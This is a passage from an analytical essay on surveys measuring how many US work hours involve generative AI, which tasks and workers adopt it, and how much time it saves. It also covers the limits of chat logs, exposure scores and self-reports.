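| One workday | 7.5 | 1 | 3 |
| None, but uses AI for work | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not use AI for work | 65.1 | 0 | 0 |

The hours in the table add up to 5.2 percent of all work hours. Bick and colleagues report 5.0 percent for the same period, so the assumptions are probably about right.

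The median user matched the worker in the economists' example, who used AI on several days for between 15 minutes and an hour each time. That comes to a little over two hours a week, less than half the average of 5.7 hours for the same period. The median is also closer than the average to the 1.5 hours a week reported by the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed.

The national figure depends heavily on the people in the top row, who are fewer than 3 percent of workers but account for about two fifths of the assisted hours. A single RPS wave includes fewer than 100 of them. Their answers are also the vaguest, since "more than four hours" could mean anything up to a full working day. The total would be 4.5 percent of work hours if they all used AI for just over four hours a day, and 5.9 percent if they used it for all eight.

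It isn't clear what these people mean when they say they actively use AI for most of the day. A programmer who writes all her code with an AI assistant could reasonably give that answer. Someone who keeps a chatbot open all day and types a question every half hour might give it too, even though they spend much less time than that typing and reading.

### How accurate are the reported minutes?

To check part of their results against a second source, Bick and colleagues put the same questions on AI use into the December 2024 Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, a monthly online survey that draws on a different panel. The total share of people using AI at work was almost the same, at 27.1 percent compared with 26.5 percent in the RPS waves of August and November. But fewer workers in the second survey used AI every workday, at 6.6 percent compared with 9.0 percent in the RPS, and more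 used it on only some days.

That difference would be unimportant in a count of users, but it matters more for hours because people who use AI every day account for about 70 percent of the total in the reconstruction above. If users in the second survey spent the hours that the table suggests for their frequency of use, assisted hours would be about an eighth lower than with the RPS figures. This gap is much smaller than the uncertainty from the time brackets.

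Neither survey can show whether people correctly remember how many minutes they spent using AI, but records from workplace software could. An employer whose staff all use the same AI assistant could compare the times in the assistant's logs with what the staff report for the same week. The economists' checks on the RPS cover how many people use AI, how often, and which products they use, but don't compare reported times with logs.

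In a thesis at Delft, Voncken (2025) compared answers to a short survey with ChatGPT histories that users had exported and donated, and concluded that surveys and logs capture different parts of how people use the chatbot. The comparison did not link each person's survey answers to their own history, so we can't use it to check whether someone who reports half an hour a day really spends that long. People might forget short uses, which would make the RPS figure too low, or they might count the whole task they opened a chatbot for, which would make it too high. I would not assume that these errors cancel out.

 

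### AI that works unnoticed or alone

Hours of use are even harder to count for AI built into other software, which workers often overlook when they say whether they use AI. Suppose someone spends two hours writing emails in a program that suggests the ends of sentences, and accepts a suggestion every few minutes. That could count as two hours of AI-assisted work, or as only the few seconds spent accepting suggestions. The word "actively" in the question suggests the shorter time, but respondents have to decide for themselves.

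AI agents cause a different measurement problem because they carry out multi-step tasks with little attention from the person who set them. An accountant might spend 10 minutes telling an agent to match a year of invoices to payments, meet clients for three hours while it runs, and then spend 20 minutes checking the result. The accountant would be correct to answer the survey question with half an hour of active use, but that figure is a poor measure of how much of the firm's work AI did that day.

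If the job would have taken the accountant eight hours by hand, half an hour of use saved seven and a half hours, or 15 hours per hour of use, compared with a national average of about 0.4. As agents spread, assisted hours could therefore stay flat or fall while AI does more work. The question about time savings should still capture the change, since it doesn't depend on what the person was doing while the AI worked.

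People may also answer differently. Another accountant might watch the agent for the full three hours and report all three. Someone who runs five agents at once can't report more than a full working day, however much the agents get done.

When AI replaces a person's work completely, the survey may miss nearly all of that work. If a company stops hiring a freelance translator and gives the texts to AI, the survey would count only the few minutes an employee spends uploading and checking them, and the translator's hours would disappear from the total. Bick and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their economic model, in which workers have to operate the technology, so AI can never fully automate a job.

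Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports on a July 2026 survey in which Epoch AI and Ipsos asked 1,106 employed US adults about ten common office and professional tasks. One in five said that AI now handled all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common, at 7.1 percent of respondents, followed by reading work documents at 5.7 percent and maintaining records at 5.3 percent.

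AI rarely did all or nearly all of a task. Among people who designed computer systems or software, 57 percent used AI for it, but only 10 percent said that AI did all or nearly all of the task. For each of the other nine tasks, that share was below 7 percent. Epoch AI also found that workers used 66 percent of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. This suggests that people don't always spend long on a task after using AI, which would keep their active time short.

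The one-in-five figure can't be converted into hours, because it counts a person whether the task used to take a colleague five minutes a month or two days a week. The colleague may also have moved on to other work. But the figure does show that AI now does some work that used to take up other people's hours, which a question about one's own active use doesn't measure.

### Why chat logs cannot supply the figure

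AI companies have records of what their users type, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have published studies of them. These cover far more conversations than any survey could, and they don't depend on memory. But the share of working hours that involves AI is a fraction:

hours that all workers spend using AI ÷ hours that all workers work

The logs don't record total working hours, the denominator of this share. As Equitable Growth points out, they have no information about people who don't use AI, and more than half of American workers don't use it for their jobs. They also don't record how long users worked, so ten messages in one day could come from someone who worked four hours or someone who worked twelve.

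Each AI company's logs cover only its own product, so they can miss part of the time a person spends using AI. Someone who uses ChatGPT in the morning and Microsoft Copilot in the afternoon appears as a light user of both. The logs also record messages rather than time spent. If 20 minutes pass between two messages, the user may have been studying the answer or may have gone to lunch. A researcher could count any gap shorter than, say, ten minutes as use, but the total would then depend on the cutoff.

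It is hard to tell from logs even which work people use AI for. Researchers usually sort chats into the tasks listed in O*NET, a Labor Department database that describes what people in each occupation do. Many of those tasks combine an activity with a purpose, such as drafting legal documents or preparing research reports. To choose the right task, a researcher needs to know the user's occupation, which is often unclear from the chat. A lawyer's request to tighten a paragraph of a contract looks much like a student's request to tighten an essay.

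As a result, a few general tasks account for a large share of the chats. Equitable Growth reports that the studies' methods classify more than 15 percent of OpenAI chats as editing written materials or documents, although O*NET lists that task for occupations that employ only 2.4 percent of workers. The ten most common tasks account for 46 to 61 percent of use in the chat data, depending on the company, but only 22 percent in the RPS, where workers choose from the main tasks of their own occupation. When the economists compared the RPS with logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, the correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4, where 1 means perfect agreement.

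That disagreement may arise partly because people choose different products for different work. Equitable Growth suggests that chat logs would be more reliable for basic activities than for detailed tasks. The sources agree better on basic activities, and writing ranks first in both OpenAI's logs and earlier waves of the RPS.

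## Why most users apply AI to only part of their work

The average user uses AI for about an eighth of the working week, either because workers haven't yet learned its other uses or because it isn't worth using for the rest of their work. Since August 2025, the RPS has asked about individual tasks to find out what workers use AI for. Equitable Growth published the results in September 2026.

### Ten tasks for each worker

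The O*NET database divides work into 2,040 detailed activities, too many to ask each person about, so the survey starts with the person's occupation. Respondents type in a job title and either pick one of the suggestions that appear or choose from the five most likely matches. They then see the ten most important tasks for that occupation, according to O*NET, and tick the ones they do. The average worker ticks 4.7. AI users next see the tasks they ticked, with the question "For which of these activities do you regularly use Generative AI?" A task's adoption rate is the share of people doing that task who use AI for it.

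These rates are probably somewhat low. The word "regularly" excludes occasional use, which the survey's main question about AI at work counts. An office manager who uses a chatbot only to polish emails may also find no matching task on the list. The lists also treat each occupation's tasks as fixed, although AI may be changing them. Among European workers who use a computer at work, *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) reports that AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than comparable non-users to say they had lost tasks, and 10 points more likely to say they had gained new ones. Still, the ranking of tasks by AI use is similar from one RPS wave to the next, with correlations of about 0.75, which would not happen if respondents ticked tasks carelessly.

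The table below shows the distribution of adoption rates over four waves, from August 2025 to May 2026. Larger occupations and more common tasks have more weight.

| Share of workers using AI (%) | Occupations in this range (%) | Tasks in this range (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0.8 | 25.7 |
| 10–20 | 17.9 | 31.2 |
| 20–30 | 12.7 | 21.6 |
| 30–40 | 13.7 | 10.5 |
| 40–50 | 14.8 | 8.1 |
| 50–60 | 14.2 | 2.7 |
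| 60–70 | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| 70–80 | 14.9 | 0 |
| 80–90 | 0.8 | 0 |

Only 43 percent of tasks have AI adoption rates above 20 percent, about half the share of occupations that do. Adoption exceeds 70 percent in nearly 16 percent of occupations but not in any single task.

An occupation can have a higher AI adoption rate than any of its tasks because using AI for one task is enough to make someone a user. Suppose a job consists of three tasks, and half of the workers use AI for each one. If the same half use it for all three, the occupation's adoption rate is 50 percent. If workers decided independently about each task, 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent, would use AI for at least one. Adoption rates near 80 percent, like those of public relations specialists and financial advisors, are therefore possible even if there is no single task for which nearly everyone uses AI.

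People most often use AI for reading, writing and analysis. It helps 61 percent of those who read documents to gather technical information, 61 percent of those who prepare research reports, 58 percent of those who look for trends in data and 55 percent of those who develop marketing plans. Nobody in the sample regularly used it for tasks such as driving trucks, collecting specimens from patients and presenting menus to customers.

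Two of the tasks with no reported AI use, arranging deliveries and recording repairs, are paperwork that a chatbot could plausibly help with. But the ranking includes tasks with as few as 20 respondents. If one person in ten used AI for such a task, a sample of 20 would include no AI users about one time in eight.

The midpoints of the table's ranges suggest that workers use AI for roughly a fifth of all the tasks they perform. About 42 percent of workers used AI in these waves, so if users and non-users do about the same number of tasks, the average user must apply it to nearly half of their main tasks. Yet users spend only an eighth of their hours with it, so the AI part of most of these tasks must be small or quick. A researcher might ask a chatbot to summarize three papers and spend the next two days writing the report without it.

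### When a worker uses AI for a task

Equitable Growth's economists explain these choices with a simple rule. A worker uses AI for a task when

gain from AI ≥ task cost + worker cost + remainder

The gain is how much more productive AI makes people at the task. In this model, everyone who does the task gets the same gain, so only the costs differ from person to person.

The task cost covers obstacles that everyone doing the task faces. A payroll clerk may be barred from pasting salaries into a chatbot. A doctor who acts on a wrong answer about a treatment is liable for the harm. Someone has to check any output that must be right, and checking a page of figures can take as long as doing the work by hand. Some tasks also need a lot of trial and error before AI helps.

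The worker cost covers obstacles that affect a person across tasks, such as weak computer skills, distrust of AI or lack of practice. It also includes an employer's ban on all AI tools, whereas a rule against uploading customer data raises the cost of particular tasks. The remainder reflects how well AI suits a particular person doing a particular task. One programmer may find AI easy to use for code but very hard to use for brainstorming, while another may find the opposite.

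Suppose AI would save the invented building-supply firm 30 minutes a week on writing product descriptions and another 30 on summarizing customer accounts. Checking the descriptions takes 5 minutes. The account summaries require 25 minutes of extra work, because someone must first remove private data and every figure matters. The marketing manager knows the tool well, so using it adds only 2 minutes. The salesperson rewrites each request several times, which adds 20.

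| | Gain | Marketing manager's cost | Salesperson's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 30 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 + 20 = 25 |
| Customer accounts | 30 | 25 + 2 = 27 | 25 + 20 = 45 |

The manager uses AI for both tasks and the salesperson only for the descriptions, although AI could do all of this work equally well. If a colleague gave the salesperson a ready-made request for the accounts that saved 20 minutes of fiddling, the remainder would be −20, the total would fall to 25, and the salesperson would use AI for the accounts too.

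Learning to write a good request takes time mostly at the start, but checking the output takes time every week. If people limit their use of AI because they are inexperienced, their use should spread to more tasks as they get used to it. If they limit it because of the checking, practice won't help much, and use will stay limited until AI makes fewer mistakes or its mistakes matter less.

### Where predictions of AI use go wrong

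Economists predicted which jobs AI would affect well before they could observe who used it. Their exposure scores estimate how much AI could speed up a task or occupation. These scores measure the gain in the adoption rule but not the costs.

The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2024). They rated O*NET tasks by whether a language model as capable as GPT-4 could at least double a worker's productivity, and scored each occupation by the share of its tasks that passed. Their three versions of the score assume progressively more capable AI. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) instead compared the abilities an occupation requires with those AI systems had already demonstrated. Webb (2020) looked for overlap between job tasks and patents. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) predicted which occupations were exposed to machine learning.

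Equitable Growth compared all of these scores with the adoption rates in the RPS. The table shows how much of the variation in adoption each score accounts for, where 100 percent would be a perfect prediction.

| Exposure score | Differences between occupations explained (%) | Differences between tasks explained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | 53 | – |
| Eloundou and colleagues, most capable AI | 50 | 44 |
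| Eloundou and colleagues, middle version | 40 | 34 |
| Webb | 23 | – |
| Eloundou and colleagues, least capable AI | 5 | 7 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 1 | – |

The best scores are useful, but they leave about half of the differences in adoption between occupations unexplained. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that 52 percent of surveyed Korean workers used generative AI for work, and that adoption was higher in occupations that scored higher on an index built with Felten and colleagues' method. In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) also found that some scores predict adoption much better than others. Scores based on AI's benchmark results did better than those based on patents or focused on language models.

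To see where the predictions fail, Equitable Growth calculated the adoption rate one would expect for each occupation given its score from Eloundou and colleagues, in the version with the most capable AI. Among receptionists the expected rate was 54.0 percent and the actual rate 7.6 percent. (The 54 percent is not a forecast that Eloundou and colleagues made. It is roughly how common AI use is in occupations with similar scores.)

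| Occupation | Expected (%) | Actual (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0 | 7.6 |
| Medical secretaries | 61.0 | 16.8 |
| Bank tellers | 51.8 | 18.1 |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0 | 30.1 |
| Data entry keyers | 56.1 | 26.7 |
| Chief executives | 52.4 | 79.7 |
| Special education teachers | 38.6 | 70.9 |
| Construction equipment operators | 19.5 | 60.7 |

Most of the occupations with much less AI use than expected are clerical. Equitable Growth's economists suggest that people in these jobs may have weaker technical skills or less reason to produce more, and that fixed procedures, compliance rules and confidential data limit their use of AI. Task-level figures support the explanation about rules and data. Only 5 percent of people who prescribe treatments or medical devices use AI for that task, compared with an expected 26 percent. Among people who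 check materials or documents for accuracy or compliance, only 8 percent use AI to do so, compared with an expected 28 percent.

Adoption may be low among receptionists simply because much of their job is answering the phone, greeting visitors and booking appointments, and it's hard to use a chatbot for that while a caller waits. Software that books appointments over the phone could take over some of this work, but, like AI that replaces a freelance translator, it would hardly show up in the survey. A low adoption rate in such a job may therefore be a poor guide to whether AI will affect it.

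At the other extreme, the economists point out that executives, teachers and others who use AI more than expected tend to have a lot of freedom in how they work. The 61 percent figure for construction equipment operators is harder to believe. If the true rate were 20 percent, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce that result, even in a sample of 20, but some respondents may have picked the wrong occupation or answered carelessly. A list of the largest gaps will tend to include such errors.

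In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on exposure scores by adding factors the scores omit. They used a survey of German employees linked to administrative records, and assumed that AI is worth using for a task only if it is profitable compared with the worker who already does it. That depends on the AI's productivity and cost, and on the worker's productivity and wage. A high exposure score therefore doesn't guarantee adoption, because the worker may still be better value.

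Exposure alone explained 14 percent of the differences in AI use between German occupations, and the new index explained almost 60 percent. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because Lindenlaub and colleagues had no direct measure of the cost of using AI and inferred it for each task from how much workers used AI for that task. The index therefore already contains some of the behavior it is meant to explain. The 14 percent figure doesn't have this problem, but it is far below the roughly 50 percent that the best scores explain in the United States. One likely reason is that the German survey covers many kinds of AI, including voice assistants and robots that work alongside people, while the RPS covers only generative AI.

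### People who do the same task differ more than the tasks do

Most of the variation in AI use is between people who do the same task, so a score for the task can't explain it. Equitable Growth used 55,634 worker-task pairs to test how well various factors predict whether a worker uses AI for a given task.

| Facts used for the prediction | Variation explained (%) |
|---|---|
| The task | 11 |
| The task and the worker's age, sex, race and education | 13 |
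| The task and the individual worker | 44 |

Knowing the task only slightly improves a prediction of whether a worker uses AI for it, and knowing the worker's age or education adds almost nothing. The prediction improves enormously when the statistical model allows each worker a general tendency to use AI across tasks. This tendency includes the effects of everything about a person that stays the same from task to task, such as their skills, attitudes, occupation and employer, and how readily they tick boxes in surveys.

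Part of the jump to 44 percent follows almost automatically from the fact that more than half of workers don't use AI for their job at all. Once we know who they are, we know that they use AI for none of their tasks. If 42 percent of workers are users and each applies AI to half of their tasks, the split between users and non-users alone accounts for over a third of the variation. The 44 percent figure is therefore stronger evidence that something about people or their workplaces determines who uses AI than evidence of why users apply it to only half of their tasks.

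The other 56 percent doesn't depend on the task alone or the person alone. Some of it must be error, since people forget things and read the same task description differently. The rest is the remainder in the adoption rule, which reflects how well AI suits a particular person for a particular task.

### Does experience carry over to other tasks?

Equitable Growth's economists suspect that learning explains some of the differences between people. Someone who has used AI for one task knows how to ask for things and when to distrust the answer, so trying it on another task takes less effort. To look for this effect, they examined how long people had used AI and their use of it for other tasks and outside work.

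People who had already been using AI six months before the survey used it for 0.43 more tasks than newer users, after adjusting for occupation, age, sex and the number of tasks they did. That is about 9 percent of the 4.7 tasks the average worker performs. Experience may not explain the difference, because people who took up AI early were probably keener on it to begin with and might use it for more tasks regardless of what they had learned.

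To get around this, the economists needed something that makes people more likely to use AI but has nothing to do with how keen they are. They used the rest of each worker's job. Imagine two managers who both draw up staff schedules. One also analyzes data, which many people do with AI, while the other inspects equipment, which few people do with it. If skills carry over, the manager who analyzes data should be more likely to use AI for the schedules too. The economists based the comparison on how often *other* people use AI for data analysis and inspections, so that the managers' own enthusiasm would not affect it. (Economists call this kind of outside influence an instrument.)

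On this measure, using AI for 10 percentage points more of one's other tasks raises the chance of using it for a given task by 5.4 to 7.0 points. This effect is large, but it depends on the assumption that people with different mixes of tasks are equally keen on AI. The 7.0 estimate comes from comparing workers across all occupations, where that assumption is hard to believe because people who like computers tend to choose jobs that involve them. The 5.4 estimate comes from comparing workers within occupation groups, but these are still so broad that one includes both chief executives and restaurant managers.

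A comparison within detailed occupations would be much more convincing, because it would best separate learning from people's choice of job. When the economists tried it, the effect fell from 5.4 points to 1.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −5 to +8. People in the same detailed occupation do nearly the same tasks, so there was hardly any variation left to compare, and the economists call this estimate unreliable. The result is unclear and doesn't show that learning is unimportant.

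Employer-paid subscriptions are another possible explanation. People whose tasks suit AI are more likely to work for a company that provides one, and having one makes AI easier to use for every task, whether or not they have learned anything.

That explanation is less convincing for AI use outside work. Equitable Growth used the same method to estimate that people whose job tasks lead them to use AI at work are 50 percentage points more likely to use it in their own time, with a confidence interval from about 25 to 76 points. Few employers tell staff to use AI in their personal lives, so some skill or habit probably carries over from work. This comparison was also made only within broad occupation groups.

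Even if experience caused all of the difference between long-time and newer users, six months or more of practice would add less than half a task. A strong learning effect is also hard to reconcile with average hours per user, which have been flat since late 2024, unless a steady supply of beginners has held the average down.

### What employers do

The strongest known predictor of whether someone uses AI at work is whether their employer encourages it. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries. Among those who had received neither AI tools nor training from their employer, 47 percent used AI if the employer encouraged it and 10 percent if it did not. Providing tools was less strongly associated with use. Among workers with neither encouragement nor training, 21 percent used AI if their employer provided tools and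 10 percent if it did not.

Within each country, workers' age, sex, education, occupation, industry and firm size together explained 16 to 19 percent of the variation in who used AI. Adding employer encouragement raised this to 42 to 47 percent. Some apparent differences between individuals in the RPS may therefore be differences between employers, because each respondent has only one main job.

These are correlations, as Bick and colleagues stress, and the cause could partly run the other way. Companies have more reason to promote AI where it is already useful, and people who use it are more likely to notice and remember management's messages about it. The 37-point gap is large enough that encouragement probably explains some of it, but encouraging staff to use AI would probably raise use by less than that.

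The comparison also doesn't show how bans affect adoption. The 10 percent adoption rate among workers without encouragement covers both those whose employers forbid AI and those whose employers have never mentioned it. Some workers may also use AI despite a ban and deny it.

More surprisingly, workers who had received AI training were no more likely to use AI than those who had not, once Bick and colleagues accounted for encouragement and tools. Equitable Growth nevertheless cites the same research when it suggests that employers could speed up learning through "training, coaching, or encouragement". That research supports encouragement much better than training. Training might still help people use AI better or for more tasks, which a yes-or-no question about use would not show.

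Research on German employees comes closer to measuring how deeply people use AI. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a survey of almost 10,000 people from the second half of 2024, which Lindenlaub and colleagues also used. Under its broad definition, 64 percent used AI at work, but only about 20 percent used it often or always. Only a third of users said that their employer had introduced their main AI tool. Of those, 45 percent used AI often or always, compared with 23 percent of people who had found their main tool themselves.

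The difference in use between people whose employer had introduced an AI tool and other people was small for chatbots and other text tools, but larger for tools that are expensive or hard to fit into existing work. About half of the people with an employer-introduced tool used AI for diagnosis or analysis, compared with about 30 percent of the others. The adoption rule predicts this pattern. A worker can open a free chatbot alone, but only an employer can buy a specialized system, connect it to company records and get legal approval for it. Those steps make AI easier to use for particular tasks in ways that a worker's own practice cannot.

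Arntz and colleagues also found more training among people whose employer had introduced their main AI tool. That difference disappeared when they compared people at the same workplace, so it seems to reflect which employers offer training in general. People with employer-introduced tools also used AI more often, and this difference remained within workplaces. Whether people had found AI themselves or received it from their employer, those who increased their use were mostly better educated and in more complex jobs.

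### Too little practice or too little to gain

People doing the same task differ widely in whether they use AI for it, which is the best argument that workers have yet to learn what AI can do. About 39 percent of those who prepare research reports don't regularly use AI for that task. If AI would save them as much time as it saves regular users, they are missing out on that time.

Equitable Growth's adoption rule assumes that everyone doing a task gains equally from AI, so any difference in who uses it for that task must come from differences in the barriers they face. But real gains surely differ. A lawyer who can write a standard clause from memory in two minutes has less to gain from AI than a colleague who needs twenty, even if both know the tool equally well. Lindenlaub and colleagues allow for this by comparing AI with the particular worker. A survey that records who uses AI, but not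 how much non-users would gain from it, can't show whether non-users face high barriers or would benefit little.

The learning explanation is more convincing for people who don't use AI than for those who do. If non-users had all tried AI and correctly decided against it, encouragement shouldn't predict who uses it. Bick and colleagues also found that American workers, who get more encouragement than Europeans, are less likely to say they avoid AI because it isn't useful for their job. The same chatbot shouldn't be much more useful in one country than another, although differences in the mix of jobs could explain part of this.

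The evidence on existing users points more toward AI not being worth using for much of their remaining work, at least as they now do that work. They already use AI for about half of their main tasks. Those with more experience use it for, on average, less than half a task more, and the average hours users spend with AI have hardly changed. Much of the rest of their work involves physical tasks, private data or decisions for which someone is liable. Better models, new rules or reorganized jobs could make AI worth using for more of it, but practice alone probably won't.

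Clerical workers would make a good test because the predicted gains are large and few of them use AI. An insurance company could pick half of its claims clerks at random and give them an approved tool, permission to use it with customer files, and some coaching. If most of them still used it for their main tasks six months later, the obstacle would have been inexperience or the employer's rules. If they had gone back to their old methods, the exposure scores probably overstate what AI can do for them.

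## How much time AI saves

The average worker who uses AI reports that it saves about two hours a week. Across all workers, the average saving was 2.1 percent of working hours in August 2026. Both figures depend on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI. Researchers who timed people doing the work found that such guesses can be far off, and sometimes wrong about whether AI saved any time at all.

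### The question and its arithmetic

The RPS measures time savings by having people who used generative AI for their job in the previous week estimate how much longer the same work would have taken without access to AI. They first get a reminder of how many hours they worked, then choose a bracket, from less than one additional hour to more than four.

Bick and colleagues first reported answers for November 2024. Of the people who had used AI in the previous week, 33 percent said it saved them an hour or less, 26 percent said two hours, 20 percent three hours and 20 percent four hours or more. The economists divided each person's saved hours by the hours that person had worked, so two hours saved in a 40-hour week counted as 5 percent. Users saved an average of 5.4 percent, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. About 26 percent of workers were users by the survey's count at the time, which gives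 the figure for everyone:

26% × 5.4% = 1.4 percent of all hours

The economists later raised the adoption rate for that month to 31.0 percent to account for users the survey had missed. The share of work hours assisted by AI also rose, from about 3.4 to 4.1 percent, but estimated time savings stayed at 1.4 percent. Unless the missed users saved almost no time, the 2024 estimate of time savings is probably a little too low, and savings have grown somewhat less since then than the series shows.

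The table below combines the time-savings series from Bick and colleagues with the adoption rates given earlier. The August 2026 figures come from Harvard University's tracker. The last column shows savings divided by adoption, converted into hours.

| Wave | All work hours saved (%) | Workers using AI (%) | Hours saved per user in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1.41 | 31.0 | 1.8 |
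| February 2025 | 1.62 | – | – |
| May 2025 | 1.81 | 35.1 | 2.1 |
| August 2025 | 1.75 | 37.4 | 1.9 |
| November 2025 | 2.00 | 40.7 | 2.0 |
| February 2026 | 2.16 | 43.4 | 2.0 |
| May 2026 | 2.17 | 45.2 | 1.9 |
| August 2026 | 2.1 | 40.5 | 2.1 |

Time savings rose by 0.4 percentage points in the first six months and by about the same amount over the next year. They have barely changed since February 2026. The average user has saved about two hours a week throughout.

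The August 2026 wave looks odd here as well. Adoption fell by a tenth from the previous wave and assisted hours fell by 16 percent, but hours saved fell by only 3 percent. Losing mainly light users would not explain this, because assisted hours would then have fallen by less than adoption did.

Figures for particular groups are less reliable than the national ones. Bick and colleagues report that savings in business and financial occupations rose from 1.5 percent of hours in early 2025 to 3.2 percent a year later, which is plausible given how much more these workers were using AI. But they also report that savings in administrative support and waste management, an industry group that includes temp agencies and cleaning firms, were between 0.7 and 1.3 percent for four quarters and then jumped to 3.5 percent in the spring of 2026. A handful of respondents could produce that jump.

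### Savings per hour of use

As calculated earlier, the August 2026 figures imply that each hour of AI use saves about 24 minutes. A task that takes 60 minutes with AI would therefore take about 84 minutes without it, so AI cuts the time by about 29 percent.

This ratio depends on an imprecise estimate of assisted hours. The brackets in the RPS allow any share of assisted hours from about 2.1 to 8.5 percent in that wave, so an hour of use could have saved between a quarter of an hour and a full hour. The ratio was lower in other waves, at 0.34 in both November 2024 and May 2026, so there is little sign in workers' answers that better models saved them more time per hour of use.

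Bick and colleagues' own estimate is 0.33. They weighted the November 2024 answers by wages, which gave savings of 1.9 percent and assisted hours of 5.7 percent:

1.9 ÷ 5.7 = 0.33

Without the wage weights, the same wave gives a ratio of about 1.4 ÷ 3.4, or 0.42. Weighting by wages raises assisted hours much more than it raises savings, so better-paid workers apparently saved less time per hour of AI use.

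The economists note that a gain of 33 percent per hour of use is similar to the average of 27 percent in several randomized trials. But the similarity depends on assuming that each person's use was at the midpoint of their possible range of hours. If most people's use was nearer the bottom of the range, the gain per hour would be much higher than in the trials.

A comparison of occupations gives a lower number. Bick and colleagues plotted time savings against AI use for each occupation group and found a slope of 0.17. Groups that spent 10 percentage points more of their hours using AI saved, on average, only 1.7 points more.

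The slope is lower than the average because workers in occupations that use AI heavily saved less time per hour of use. People in personal services used AI for 1.3 percent of their hours and saved 0.4 percent, or 0.31 hours per hour of use. People in computing used it for nearly 12 percent and saved 2.5 percent, or 0.21 hours per hour of use. Use was 10.7 points higher in computing than in personal services and savings were 2.1 points higher, which is 0.20 hours saved for each extra hour of use.

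Some of this pattern may be real, since people presumably start with the tasks where AI helps most and then move on to tasks where it helps less. But the survey's answer brackets would produce the same pattern even if every hour of use saved the same amount of time. A programmer who uses AI for 30 hours a week and would otherwise have needed 12 more hours can only answer "more than four". Counting the four groups of answers from November 2024 as one, two, three and four hours gives an average of 2.3 hours, close to the 2.2 that the economists report. They therefore seem to have counted people in the top group as saving little more than four hours each. The programmer would then appear to save about 0.13 hours per hour of use (4 ÷ 30), when she actually saves 0.4 (12 ÷ 30).

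Random error in measuring AI use would flatten the line further. The chart used data from 933 users in 12 occupation groups, fewer than 80 per group on average, so some groups will by chance have looked like heavier or lighter users than they were.

### Who gets the hours

The Northeastern University survey is the best source on people who save a lot of time, because it distinguishes those who save eight hours or more a week. Lazer and colleagues ran it online from June to August 2026. Its respondents included 20,275 workers, of whom 9,065 used AI for work at least once a month.

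Nine percent of workers got over half of all the time saved. Another 24 percent saved between one and eight hours a week, and 12 percent used AI at least monthly but saved less than an hour a week. When Lazer and colleagues valued each hour by the worker's household income, the top 10 percent of workers got 68 percent of the value. Household income is a crude measure of what a person's hour is worth, since it includes a partner's pay, but better-paid people clearly get more of the benefit.

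Much of the inequality in time saved comes from who uses AI. Among workers with a graduate degree, 59 percent saved at least an hour a week, compared with 20 percent of high school graduates. But 74 percent of workers with a graduate degree used AI for work every month, compared with 30 percent of high school graduates. Among users alone, about 80 percent of those with a graduate degree and 67 percent of high school graduates saved an hour or more. Three quarters of workers in information and technology saved at least an hour a week, compared with half in professional services, a quarter in health care and social assistance, and a fifth in hospitality. Among men, 38 percent saved that much time, compared with 27 percent of women.

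Among users with formal training from their employer, 83 percent saved at least an hour, compared with 67 percent of other users. Training may help people get more out of AI, even though the research described earlier found that it didn't predict who uses AI. Employers probably also train the people whose jobs suit AI best, which could explain some of the difference.

The Northeastern survey implies larger total savings than the RPS. If the top 9 percent of workers each saved eight hours a week and the next 24 percent each saved one, the lowest amounts that fit their answers, the average over all workers would be 0.96 hours, or 2.4 percent of a 40-hour week. If the two groups saved ten and three hours instead, the average would be 4 percent, nearly twice the RPS figure.

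The Census Bureau asked a similar question in March 2026 and got much lower answers. It asked people who had used AI at work in the last week how many more hours they would have needed without it. They could also answer that AI saved them no time or made their work take longer. The last column of the table assumes that 38.5 percent of workers had used AI that week, the share calculated earlier.

| Effect on time last week | Users (%) | All workers (%) |
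|---|---|---|
| Needed more time with AI | 3 | 1 |
| No time saved | 10 | 4 |
| Saved less than 1 hour | 25 | 10 |
| Saved 1 to 2 hours | 31 | 12 |
| Saved 3 to 4 hours | 15 | 6 |
| Saved more than 4 hours | 15 | 6 |

If people in the top group saved five hours each, the average user saved about 1.8 hours, and the time saved is 1.8 percent of all workers' hours. If they saved ten hours each, it is 2.5 percent. The RPS figure for that quarter, 2.2 percent, is between the two.

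The Census answers are hard to reconcile with Northeastern's. The Census Bureau found that only 6 percent of workers saved more than four hours, while Lazer and colleagues found that 9 percent saved at least eight. Adoption grew a little between March and the summer, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. The Northeastern sample came from paid online panels, which might attract unusually heavy users. People may also give higher numbers for how much time AI saves them in general than for one particular week, which could have been slow.

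I trust the Census Bureau and the RPS more on the total time saved. The surveys broadly agree on how that time is distributed among workers. Assuming the top group saved five hours, the 12 percent of workers in the Census survey who saved three hours or more accounted for about two thirds of all the time saved.

### What can go wrong with the answers

To estimate how much time AI saves them, workers have to imagine how long the same work would have taken without it. A comparison between countries suggests that these estimates are uncertain. A study of Danish workers by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, with data up to late 2024, found that AI users saved 2.8 percent of their hours, or about one hour a week, according to The Star's *Not so fast! AI isn't saving companies much time or money* (2025). American users reported saving nearly twice as much at about the same time.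 Differences in jobs may explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it.

Some individual answers also seem high. In the RPS, 11.5 percent of people who had used AI on only one day of the previous week said it saved them four hours or more, which is at least half a working day. That could happen if someone used it for a large job.

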